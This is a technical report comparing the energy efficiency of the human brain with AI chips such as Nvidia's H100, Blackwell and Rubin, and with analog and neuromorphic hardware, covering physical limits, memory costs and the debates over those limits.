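Chip makers publish both FLOP/s and watts, but the figures don't always allow a fair comparison. Nvidia advertises 1.98e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and a power draw of up to 700 watts for the H100, the chip that most AI companies used in 2023 and 2024. But the advertised rate assumes "sparsity", meaning that many of the model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip can skip them. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high, or about 1e15 FLOP/s, according to the H100 datasheet (Nvidia, 2024). Dividing this "dense" rate by 700 watts gives 1.4e12 FLOP per joule.

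For Blackwell, the next generation, Nvidia gives dense rates at 8 and 4 bits and a maximum power of 1,200 watts. The 16-bit rate in Nvidia's specifications for a rack of Blackwell chips is sparse, so the table below uses half of it.

Rubin's operations per joule are harder to estimate because Nvidia publishes the chip's dense rates but not its power. Nvidia says that 40,000 Rubin chips fit in a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2,500 watts per chip, presumably including a share of the servers, networking and cooling. Sharma puts the chip alone at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which would raise Rubin's operations per joule by 9 to 39 percent.

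The last three columns of the table give the brain's efficiency as a multiple of the chip's. A value below 1 means that the chip is more efficient.

| Chip and precision | FLOP per joule | Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s (5e11 per joule) | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s (5e13 per joule) | Brain at 1e17 FLOP/s (5e15 per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4e12 | 1/3 | 35 | 3,500 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.8e12 | 1/6 | 18 | 1,800 |
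| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.1e12 | 1/4 | 24 | 2,400 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 4.2e12 | 1/8 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Blackwell, 4-bit | 8.3e12 | 1/17 | 6 | 600 |
| Rubin, 16-bit (whole site) | 1.6e12 | 1/3 | 31 | 3,100 |
| Rubin, 8-bit (whole site) | 7.0e12 | 1/14 | 7 | 700 |
| Rubin, 4-bit (whole site) | 1.4e13 | 1/28 | 4 | 360 |

(The H100 has no 4-bit mode.)

If 1e13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, every chip in the table is already more efficient than the brain. If it takes 1e17, the brain is hundreds or thousands of times as efficient as the chips. Anyone who says the brain is a thousand times as efficient as a chip is therefore assuming a high estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, perhaps without realizing it.

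The 8-bit and 4-bit rows probably give the fairest comparison, since Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for synapses. At his middle figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 4 to 18 times as many operations per joule as the chips in those rows.

Most of the recent improvement in chips has come from using fewer bits per number. Nvidia describes Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded Blackwell, as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but that compares 4-bit arithmetic with 8-bit, and the newer chip draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100. When both use 8 bits, Blackwell Ultra gets only about 25 percent more FLOP per joule. According to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Rubin's dense 4-bit and 8-bit rates are about 3.5 times Blackwell's, but its 16-bit rate is only 1.6 times as high. Chip makers can't halve the number of bits many more times, because a number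 needs at least one.

Sharma's own table puts Blackwell at about 4e13 FLOP per joule at 4 bits with sparsity, and he concludes from this that Rubin is no more efficient per chip. Nvidia's figures for Blackwell give less than half of that, 1.7e13, even with sparsity. The dense rates in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, for a 1,000-watt version, work out to 9e12 FLOP per joule, close to the value in this report's table. On these numbers, Rubin is much more efficient than Blackwell at 4 bits.

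### Peak and delivered efficiency

Every figure in the table is a peak rate. A chip reaches its peak only while all its multipliers have numbers to work on, and bringing the numbers to them takes far more energy than multiplying them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules) and that of reading a single bit from the chip's main memory at about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number would then take 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation itself.

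Programmers reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data by using each number many times once it has arrived. When a job doesn't allow this reuse, the multipliers sit idle while the chip keeps drawing power. Delivered efficiency accounts for this idle time and for the energy used by servers, networks and cooling.

Nvidia claims in its marketing that a Blackwell system running a very large language model does 25 times as much work as H100 systems at the same power. At their lowest precisions, the two chips differ in peak efficiency by only a factor of three. If the claim is even roughly right, the H100s in that comparison were running far below their peak efficiency.

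Sharma assumes that chips in 2026 deliver 1e12 FLOP per joule, a figure based on his judgment of the combined losses rather than on measurement. The brain would then be half as efficient as a chip if it performs 1e13 FLOP/s, 50 times as efficient at 1e15 and 5,000 times at 1e17. The brain's figure needs no adjustment for losses, because the 20 watts already cover everything it does, including moving signals and keeping its cells alive.

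Energy, however, is a small part of the cost of owning a chip. Ho and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100 in August 2023, and they calculate that running it at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Free electricity would save a small group only about a tenth of the combined cost, so such a group should care more about FLOP per dollar than about FLOP per joule.

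### Counting synaptic operations

Olin-Ammentorp compares brains and chips by counting the events at synapses directly. He takes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts:

- 1e14 synapses × 0.7 spikes per second = 7e13 synaptic operations per second
- 7e13 ÷ 20 watts = 3.5e12 operations per joule
- with 1e15 synapses, 3.5e13 operations per joule

He compares this range of 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule with figures from a survey of 170 AI chips and systems. Most of them fall short of even the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers come close to it or pass it. He expects the gap to close within about a decade if current trends continue.

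Nvidia's dense figures put Blackwell at 8 bits above the lower end of his range and Rubin at 4 bits well inside it. The upper end is still 2.5 times Rubin's peak. But the range depends heavily on the firing rate. If the whole brain fired as rarely as Lennie estimated for the cortex, at 0.16 spikes per second, the range would be 0.8 to 8 trillion operations per joule, and Rubin's peak would exceed all of it.

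This comparison treats a spike arriving at a synapse as equal to one operation on a chip. Olin-Ammentorp admits that this is a great simplification, but uses it because artificial neural networks are based on the same one, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Chip makers usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so if a synaptic event counts as both, the chips' figures should be halved. If dendrites do much of the brain's computing, counting synaptic events leaves out most of the computation.

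### Joules per word

Counting finished work, as Olin-Ammentorp does when he compares energy per word, avoids having to decide what a synapse does.

Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per spoken word is a middle value, and most speech falls between 4 and 12. He compares this with published measurements of 12 language models running on H100 or Blackwell chips, assuming two tokens (words or pieces of words) per word. The models' advantage over people was too large to be explained by chance.

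The result depends on batching, which means having a chip work on many people's requests at the same time, because reading a model's parameters from memory takes much longer than doing the arithmetic for one request. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To write one token, an H100 has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 21 milliseconds at Nvidia's stated memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, which the chip could finish in 0.07 milliseconds, so its multipliers are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

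If a hundred people are using the model, the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all hundred conversations before moving on to the next. A bus saves fuel in the same way, since it burns almost as much with one passenger as with fifty. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

*energy per token = m + k ÷ b*

Here *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy needed to read the parameters once, and *m* is the energy needed for each request's extra computation. In the example, *k* is 700 watts for 21 milliseconds, or about 14.6 joules, and *m* is about 0.05 joules at the H100's peak 8-bit efficiency.

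| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 29 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These numbers are rough because they assume that the chip always draws its full 700 watts and ignore the memory that each conversation needs, which limits how many fit on one chip. Still, they show that the comparison with a person depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. With one user, this model uses about five times as much energy per word as a speaking brain, but it uses less than the brain once about five requests share the chip. Smaller models depend less on batching. By the same arithmetic, a model with 10 billion parameters would use about 4 joules per word even with a single user.

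Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token, so a company that wants fast replies has to give up some efficiency. The brain avoids this tradeoff because it is efficient with a batch of one. It also doesn't have to fetch its parameters from a separate memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of the 170 systems he surveyed. At the energy cost per bit given by Ho and colleagues, reading 59 terabytes from ordinary memory once would take about 2,400 joules, which is what the brain uses in two minutes.

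A small group running a large model for its own use may therefore use the high energy per operation shown at the top of the table, while a company with millions of customers uses the low one. The group can avoid some of the extra energy use by splitting a job into parts and having many copies of the model work on them at the same time. That works for reading a thousand documents, but much less well for a proof in which every step depends on the previous one.

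It isn't clear that a person and a language model do equal work to produce a word. While a person talks, the brain is also watching the listener's face and keeping the body upright. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for these activities because a person can't switch them off, but the language model isn't doing that work. On the other hand, people often talk without much thought, and some of the models can write a competent paragraph on almost any subject.

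The larger problem is that speaking takes a person less energy per word than any other way of producing words. A novelist who writes 500 words in an eight-hour day uses 576,000 joules of brain energy, or about 1,150 joules per word, almost 200 times the figure for speech. Many models now write thousands of words of private reasoning before a short answer, and if a model writes 5,000 words to deliver 50, each delivered word takes a hundred times as much energy. A better comparison would measure the energy that a person and a model each use to finish a particular task, such as fixing a bug in a program, to the same standard. Olin-Ammentorp's result does make it hard to believe that chips are thousands of times less efficient than brains at producing fluent text, but it doesn't show how they compare on work where people have to stop and think.

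### A ceiling for digital chips

Chips keep improving, so the brain's lead today matters less than how far they can go. Ho and colleagues estimate the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. They add up the two main costs that an ideal processor would still have to pay for each 4-bit operation:

- **Switching transistors.** Each switch takes at least 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules, and each operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. If this were the only cost, the limit would lie between 3.3e14 and 1.1e18 FLOP per joule.
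- **Charging wires.** A wire has to be filled with electric charge to carry a signal. The energy this takes depends on the number and length of the wires, on how much charge they hold at a given voltage (their capacitance), and on the square of the voltage. If this were the only cost, the limit would lie between 1.5e13 and 1.3e18.

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times and combined them. The typical result was 4.7e15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits, with a spread of about a factor of five either way. They assume that the energy per operation scales with the square of the number of bits, because a circuit that multiplies numbers half as long needs only about a quarter as many parts. This puts the ceiling at 1.2e15 FLOP per joule at 8 bits and 2.9e14 at 16 bits. The 16-bit ceiling is about 207 times the H100's efficiency at the same precision.

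The brain figures fall on both sides of that ceiling:

| Brain's assumed FLOP/s | FLOP per joule | Compared with the 4-bit ceiling | Power for a 4-bit chip at the ceiling to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 5e11 | 9,400 times lower | 0.002 watts |
| 1e15 | 5e13 | 94 times lower | 0.2 watts |
| 1e17 | 5e15 | about equal | 21 watts |

If the brain's work takes 1e15 FLOP/s, ordinary digital chips could in principle do it on much less than 20 watts. If it takes 1e17, they could roughly match the brain's power use, but only at the limit of their energy efficiency and with 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic at that limit, they would need four times the brain's power. Beniaguev's detailed model of a neuron implies 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain, which would require about 430 kilowatts even at the efficiency limit.

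According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, chip efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years in recent decades. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years. Starting from Rubin's efficiency, chips would reach the brain's middle estimate of 5e13 operations per joule in about five years, at least on paper.

Real chips may stop short of the ceiling. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, leaving out the data transfers to and from main memory that now waste so much energy. Halving the number of bits has also usually doubled the efficiency of Nvidia's chips, rather than quadrupling it as the square rule implies.

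Unconventional chips might also exceed this estimate, which excludes analog computation, circuits that compute inside memory, signals carried by light, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits release as heat. Engineers want to borrow several of these features from the brain.

Other forecasts have adopted the number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, rounds it to 4e15 FLOP per joule and multiplies it by 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year to get a limit on the world's computing. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough note, uses Epoch's estimate that current technology can still improve about 200-fold. That estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' paper, so agreement among the three adds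 no new evidence.

Forethought also estimates that if an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, Landauer's principle allows roughly 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 3 million times the 1e13 that Forethought takes as today's level. Even the highest of the three brain figures is 6,000 times below that limit.

### The dispute over physical limits

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, thinks comparisons with Landauer's limit are misleading. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022) and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he argued that the brain is close to the highest energy efficiency that irreversible computers with wires can reach. If he is right, future machines of that kind are unlikely to do the brain's work on far less than 20 watts.

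Cannell's argument starts from reliability. Landauer's minimum is the energy needed to erase a bit very slowly or with frequent mistakes, and a machine that has to be fast and dependable needs many times more. Ho and colleagues accept a version of this and add a factor of 10 to 100 for it. Cannell then turns to wiring, which uses much of the brain's energy. He models a wire as a chain of steps, each about a nanometre long, and each step uses roughly Landauer's minimum to pass the bit on. In this model, a signal that crosses a few centimetres of brain uses that energy tens of millions of times, however well the wire is designed.

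In a reply titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil objects mainly to the model of the wire. Electrons in a metal push on each other and move together, like water in a full pipe, rather than handing the signal from one to the next. The energy lost depends on the wire's resistance and on the signal's voltage and speed, so thermodynamics doesn't set a fixed energy loss per nanometre.

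The wire formula that Ho and colleagues use supports DaemonicSigil on this point. One nanometre of an ordinary chip wire has a capacitance of about 2e-19 farads, and multiplying by the square of the voltage gives the energy:

- at 0.7 volts, roughly what chips use now, 1e-19 joules per nanometre
- at 0.1 volts, 2e-21 joules per nanometre

The second figure is below Landauer's minimum of about 3e-21 joules per bit, so it would be impossible if every nanometre required at least that much energy. The first is more than 30 times the minimum, so a model that assumes a high energy use per nanometre can look right when someone checks it against existing hardware.

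DaemonicSigil's reply shows that physics allows wires that use less energy, but someone would still have to build a computer that works with them. Transistors become unreliable at very low voltages. Ho and colleagues mention a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, but consider it unrealistic for a practical device and use 0.1 volts as their lower limit. Cannell's claim is more plausible as a statement about engineering than about thermodynamics.

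Even as a point about engineering, the claim that the brain is near the efficiency ceiling needs a high estimate of what the brain computes. Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies to the kind of machine in question, which is irreversible and sends its signals along wires, and a brain that does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s is 94 times below it. The brain would be near the ceiling only if each spike through a synapse were equivalent to about 100 FLOP, as in Carlsmith's high estimate, and the synapse count and firing rate were also near the top of their ranges.

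## How analog, sparse and low-precision computation save energy

The brain adds signals as electric charge, stores memories where it uses them, and works slowly at a low voltage. Its synapses are imprecise, and most of its neurons are silent at any moment. These features all save energy, and a digital chip can copy some of them. How much a chip would gain from copying each feature depends on where the brain's energy goes.

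### Where the brain's energy goes

Cells run on ATP, a molecule they make by burning glucose. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's ATP use between communication and computation. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, a commentary on their paper, explains that communication moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns inputs into a different output. In Levy and Calvert's account, a neuron computes when it makes a small estimate or prediction from the signals it receives, then sends the result in the timing of its spikes.

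The preprint *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. The rest of the brain's power goes to other regions, to keeping cells alive and to heat lost in making ATP.

If these figures are right, a cortex that used no energy for computation would save only about 3 percent of the 3.6 watts. Most of the savings worth copying would then have to come from moving less information, or using less energy to move it.

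The exact ratio of communication to computation is uncertain. Levy and Calvert's earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much. Other audits divide the energy among parts of the cell, and they disagree. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review of brain metabolism, theoretical budgets assign nearly half of neurons' energy to spikes and about a third to the effects of spikes on receiving cells, but measurements show that spikes use less than predicted. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* describes a correction that makes synapses use the most energy. That can still fit Levy and Calvert's result, because they count the release of chemicals at synapses as communication. Someone who counted everything at a synapse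 as computation would get a ratio far below 35.

### Adding with electric charge

A neuron adds its inputs without an adding circuit. Spikes arriving at its synapses make charge flow into the cell, and the combined charge from all the synapses changes the cell's voltage.

Engineers can do something similar with a grid of wires. Each input is a voltage on one of the rows, and each weight is the conductance of a resistor that joins a row to a column (conductance measures how easily current flows). The current through a resistor is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up:

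*current from a column = V₁ × G₁ + V₂ × G₂ + V₃ × G₃ + …*

With inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts and conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens, the column carries 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 microamps. A grid with a thousand rows and a thousand columns does a million multiplications this way in one step, without moving the weights.

The drawback is noise. Electric charge comes in units, such as single electrons or ions, and they move partly at random. If a signal consists of N units, it typically varies by about √N, so a receiver can tell apart only about √N levels. A number with *b* bits has 2^b levels, which means that the signal needs about 4^b units. A digital multiplier needs parts roughly in proportion to b², so its energy use grows much more slowly with precision:

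| Bits | Units of charge in an analog signal | Analog energy (4 bits = 1) | Digital energy (4 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | about 66,000 | 256 | 4 |
| 16 | about 4.3 billion | 17 million | 16 |

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes about 100,000 units of energy at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 femtojoules. He thinks digital multipliers start to become more efficient than analog ones at around that precision. Blackwell uses about 240 femtojoules per 8-bit operation at its peak, but the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for digital chips works out to 0.8 femtojoules. At 8 bits, analog multiplication therefore has a large advantage over today's chips but might have none over the best digital chips that physics allows.

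Cannell claims that the brain is near the physical limit, while Levy and Calvert say that a neuron's computation takes about 100 million times the energy of the physical ideal. These claims can both be roughly right, because Cannell counts a multiplication at every synapse, and Levy and Calvert count only the bits that a neuron sends out. By their estimate, a neuron needs 2,000 or more synaptic inputs to fire. At 100,000 units of charge each, that is 200 million units for one spike, which carries only a few bits. How close the brain is to the limit therefore depends on whether all 2,000 multiplications are necessary or a program could produce the same few bits with far less computation. High and low estimates of the brain's FLOP/s differ over the same question.

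Analog chips also have to exchange numbers with digital ones, and the converters use energy. Neurons handle this by adding in analog form and sending the result as all-or-nothing spikes, which travel long distances without picking up errors. For electronic circuits, *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the energy saving from recent analog multiply-and-add circuits at more than 37 percent over equivalent digital logic, a useful but modest gain.

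Some published figures are far higher, but they are for a single block of circuitry, called a "macro", and a whole chip is less efficient. The analog macro in *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) performs up to 136 trillion operations per joule, almost ten times Rubin's figure at 4 bits, on a manufacturing process about twenty years old. Among the earlier designs on the same process that the paper cites, those with whole-system figures reach 44 trillion or less. A fully digital block can also be very efficient if it computes inside its memory. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) cites one rated at 444 trillion operations per joule, presumably at the lowest of its precision settings, which run from 1 to 8 bits.

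### A few bits per synapse

The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They reconstructed a piece of rat hippocampus from electron-microscope images and looked for pairs or larger groups of synapses that connect the same axon to the same dendrite. These synapses have received the same signals and are on the same cell, so they should have the same strength. Size is closely related to strength, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets strength. The smaller the differences, the more distinct strengths a synapse can have.

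By the b² rule, a 4.7-bit digital multiplier needs about a twelfth of the energy of a 16-bit one, and the weights take up less than a third of the memory. Chip makers already save energy and memory this way with 4-bit arithmetic in Blackwell and Rubin, and some researchers use even fewer bits.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, used a language model with 370 million parameters whose main weights take only three values: a positive number, its negative, and zero. The chip needs no multiplier for these weights because it can add the input, subtract it or skip it. The model averaged 39.6 percent on standard language tests, against 41.1 percent for a comparable model with ordinary weights. Low precision reduced the score more when it was applied to the signals that pass between the model's layers. With 8-bit signals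 and a further change that the chip required, the average fell to 35.4 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for 16-bit signals and the same change.

Learning probably requires more precision than using what has been learned. Cannell cites research on artificial networks that suggests 5 to 8 bits per parameter for effective learning, and much less for running the trained network. Training usually changes each weight by a tiny amount at a time, and these changes are lost to rounding if the weight is stored with too few bits.

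### Mostly silent neurons

Neurons fire an average of 0.16 to 1 times per second, so only 0.16 to 1 percent of them fire in any hundredth of a second. A silent neuron sends no signal for its synapses to transmit. This saves energy on communication, which uses most of the energy, according to Levy and Calvert.

Graphics chips are bad at exploiting sparsity. They get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and when zeros are scattered randomly through a block, they multiply the zeros too. A program can instead store only the nonzero weights, but it must then also record their positions. Over a third of the three-valued weights in Abreu and colleagues' model are zeros, yet storing a typical block in sparse form would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing it in full.

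In a reply to Byrnes, Cannell estimated that representing the brain's connections as a full grid raises the computation needed from 1e14 FLOP/s to about 1e17. Neurons connect to only a fraction of their neighbours. The grid therefore has ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and most entries are zero. Updating 1e15 entries 100 times a second takes 1e17 operations. Byrnes answered that a program doesn't have to represent every neuron separately. If the brain represents a thing by a random-looking set of active neurons, a computer could represent it by a serial number. This shortcut, like his others, depends on knowing what the neurons are computing.

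AI developers have copied sparsity in a coarser form that suits their chips. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, for each token. The chip still multiplies full blocks of numbers, but far fewer of them. The brain is several times sparser. All 671 billion parameters also have to be in memory because the router could pick any expert, so at 8 bits per parameter the model needs nine 80-gigabyte chips, even though the parameters used for each token would fill less than half of one.

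### Low voltage and low speed

Neurons signal at about 70 millivolts, a tenth of the voltage in a modern chip. Because a wire's energy use is proportional to the square of the voltage, this difference alone could cut it by a factor of 100.

Chip designers can lower the voltage too, but transistors then switch more slowly and produce more errors. Cannell calculates that a switch holding a single electron at 70 millivolts would have an error rate of at least 6 percent. A synapse can work at that voltage because it averages over many thousands of charges, while digital logic usually needs every bit to be correct.

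Speed also affects power use. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. Cannell estimates that digital circuits at the brain's voltage could still switch millions of times a second, so low voltage doesn't fully explain why neurons are slow. He attributes their slowness to power limits, since a brain-like machine that used 10 watts at the speed of neurons would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster.

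Engineers could build large, slow, low-voltage chips, but few buyers would want them. An owner who runs chips at a thousandth of their normal speed needs a thousand times as many to do the same work, and electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning a chip. The tradeoff was different for the brain. Slow synapses took few resources to grow, so the brain could evolve trillions of them, but every extra watt required more food.

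### Memory beside the arithmetic

A chip uses far more energy to fetch numbers than to do arithmetic with them, as Ho and colleagues' figures imply. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an even higher ratio, about 64,000 to 1, for adding two 32-bit numbers. For language models, *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* puts the energy used to move data at about 100 times the energy used for arithmetic.

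A synapse stores its weight in its own structure and applies it there to arriving signals. Digital designers can copy this by putting memory next to the arithmetic units. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes IBM's NorthPole, a chip that keeps all of a network's weights and intermediate results in its own memory, so that only inputs and outputs move on and off the chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that NorthPole is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images. NorthPole is digital, so this gain did not require analog circuits.

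Space limits how much memory can sit beside the arithmetic units, because the fast memory used there takes six transistors per bit, as Olin-Ammentorp notes. NorthPole has 22 billion transistors, so even if all of them stored data, it could hold only 460 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would need more than 150 such chips, and a brain with 1e14 one-byte synapses would need over 200,000. For the same reason, the H100 keeps only about a thousandth of its memory close to its arithmetic units and the rest, 80 gigabytes, in separate chips beside the processor.

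Flash memory, the kind in phones and memory sticks, packs data much more tightly. *3D-NAND-CIM* describes an analog design that computes inside flash memory and fits 4.8 million weights on a square millimetre. At that density, 1e14 weights would need 21 square metres of silicon. Flash wears out if it is rewritten too often, so it suits a network that has finished learning better than one that learns all the time.

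### A hundred terabytes of synapses

A program that stored one byte for each of 1e14 synapses would need 100 terabytes of memory, which would fill 1,250 H100 chips of 80 gigabytes each. At full power, those chips would draw 875 kilowatts. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, a single H100 could in theory do the arithmetic, so the other 1,249 would be needed only for their memory.

Even 100 terabytes may be too low, because that figure leaves out the wiring. In a brain, the axon physically leads to the right neuron, but a program that copied the wiring directly would have to store an address for each synapse. Each address needs 37 bits to pick out one of 100 billion neurons, which brings the total to about 560 terabytes, though the addresses could be stored more compactly if the wiring followed a regular plan.

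*Brain Efficiency* makes the same argument with slightly different numbers. Cannell says that one GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that most AI runs on) has enough computing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. The owner therefore needs about 1,000 GPUs, which could run 1,000 copies of the brain at once but are badly wasted on one. He then estimates the power needed to bring the weights from memory to the processor, a distance of about 3 centimetres:

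- 1e15 bits × 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre × 3e7 nanometres = 3,000 joules for one pass through the weights
- 3,000 joules × 100 passes per second = 300 kilowatts

The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those than there are weights.

This estimate doesn't depend on Cannell's theory of wires, which is open to DaemonicSigil's objections. At Ho and colleagues' figure of about 5,000 femtojoules to read a bit from main memory, the same job would take 500 kilowatts.

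Reading every weight 100 times a second is wasteful, though, when most neurons are silent. A program could store each neuron's outgoing weights together in memory and read them only when that neuron fires. If 1e13 to 1e14 spikes pass through synapses each second and each requires reading an 8-bit weight, the reads would use 400 to 4,000 watts by Ho and colleagues' figure. That is still 20 to 200 times what the brain uses, but it is far less than 500 kilowatts, and the saving comes entirely from software. Speed would be less of a problem than capacity. Reading 1e14 bytes a second takes the full memory bandwidth of about 30 H100s, so a machine with enough chips to hold the weights could read them fast enough.

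Byrnes rejects the starting point and thinks that the brain stores less than about 100 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on two H100s. One reason is his guess that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information also found in a large language model from 2022, and such models take up a tiny fraction of 10 terabytes. So he suspects that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

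He also suggests why the brain might need the extra synapses. A synapse calculates as well as stores, so if the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to hold it. A computer can store the fact once and look it up each time. The brain might also need a group of about ten neighbouring synapses to make one working connection, and might repeat that connection in several nearby columns of cells.

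Critics replied that Byrnes assumes what he has to prove, since nobody knew whether a 2022 language model stored everything that human-level language requires. Later models write far better, and many still fit in a few hundred gigabytes, so this objection is now somewhat weaker for language. It is stronger for skills such as handling objects, where machines are further behind humans.

Cannell replied that a small network is not necessarily an efficient one. A compressed network uses all of its parameters to answer any question, while a larger one can use only the relevant parameters, much as a reader with an index opens only the right page. The brain may have far more synapses than its knowledge requires so that it can use few of them at a time. On this view, a program that compressed the brain's knowledge into 100 gigabytes would need more computation. The smaller size would not justify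 the extra energy for an animal short of food, but it might be worthwhile for someone with two GPUs and mains electricity. As Byrnes points out, a machine that used a thousand times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Neither of them has measured how much the brain stores. The difference between two chips and 1,250 matters far more to a small group than the cost of the arithmetic. Memory may also matter for learning: if people learn from so few examples because they have an enormous number of spare synapses, a programmer who copied the brain's learning algorithm would have to buy the memory too. Byrnes calls that position coherent but thinks it is mostly wrong.

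### Results from neuromorphic and analog chips

Neuromorphic chips combine several of these features. Most put memory beside computation, and many send spikes and compute only when one arrives. Abreu and colleagues ran their 370-million-parameter language model on Intel's Loihi 2, one of the most advanced of these chips. They compared this setup with two ordinary language models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras that draws at most 15 watts, and with their own model on an H100. Each machine handled one request at a time. The Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary version.

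| Machine and model | Millijoules per token written | Per token read, 500-token text | Per token read, 16,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| H100, same model | about 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Jetson, 400 million parameters | 719 to 1,200 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Jetson, 500 million parameters | 785 to 1,200 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 generates a token with roughly half the energy the Jetson uses at its best. Precision alone could explain this, since Loihi ran 8-bit weights and the Jetson ran 16-bit ones, which take twice as much energy to fetch. The larger Jetson model also did better on the language tests, averaging 51.1 percent compared with 39.6 percent for the model on Loihi.

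The H100 appears very inefficient at generating text because its batch contains only one request. When it reads a long text, it can process thousands of tokens together and uses a quarter of Loihi's energy. Loihi's advantage therefore comes mostly from working efficiently on one small job at a time, as a brain does.

Neuromorphic chips tend to do best on very small tasks. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with both the learning and the cart simulation running on the chip. It drew 600 times less power than an ordinary processor and made each weight update 2.8 times faster, so it used over 1,000 times less energy to train equally well. These figures were measured on real hardware, but balancing a pole is among the simplest exercises in machine learning, and a large processor uses most of its power on circuits the task doesn't require.

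*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compared SpiNNaker2, another neuromorphic chip, with a GPU and ordinary processors on a spiking network that generates paths of movement. The GPU used 15 to 18 joules per run and the ordinary processors 2.1 to 2.6, which suggests that the job was far too small for a GPU. SpiNNaker2 used the least energy for the computation itself, but sending data to and from the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the other systems, which reduced its overall advantage.

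Claims for larger models are starting to appear. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a spiking language model of about 1.5 billion parameters that ran 19.8 times as efficiently on an FPGA as on a GPU. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The paper also cites savings of up to tenfold over small GPUs for a language model on several Loihi 2 chips, much more than the twofold saving in Abreu and colleagues' preliminary results. For its own model, *SpikeMLLM* presents a circuit design written in code, which needs further work before it can be manufactured as a chip.

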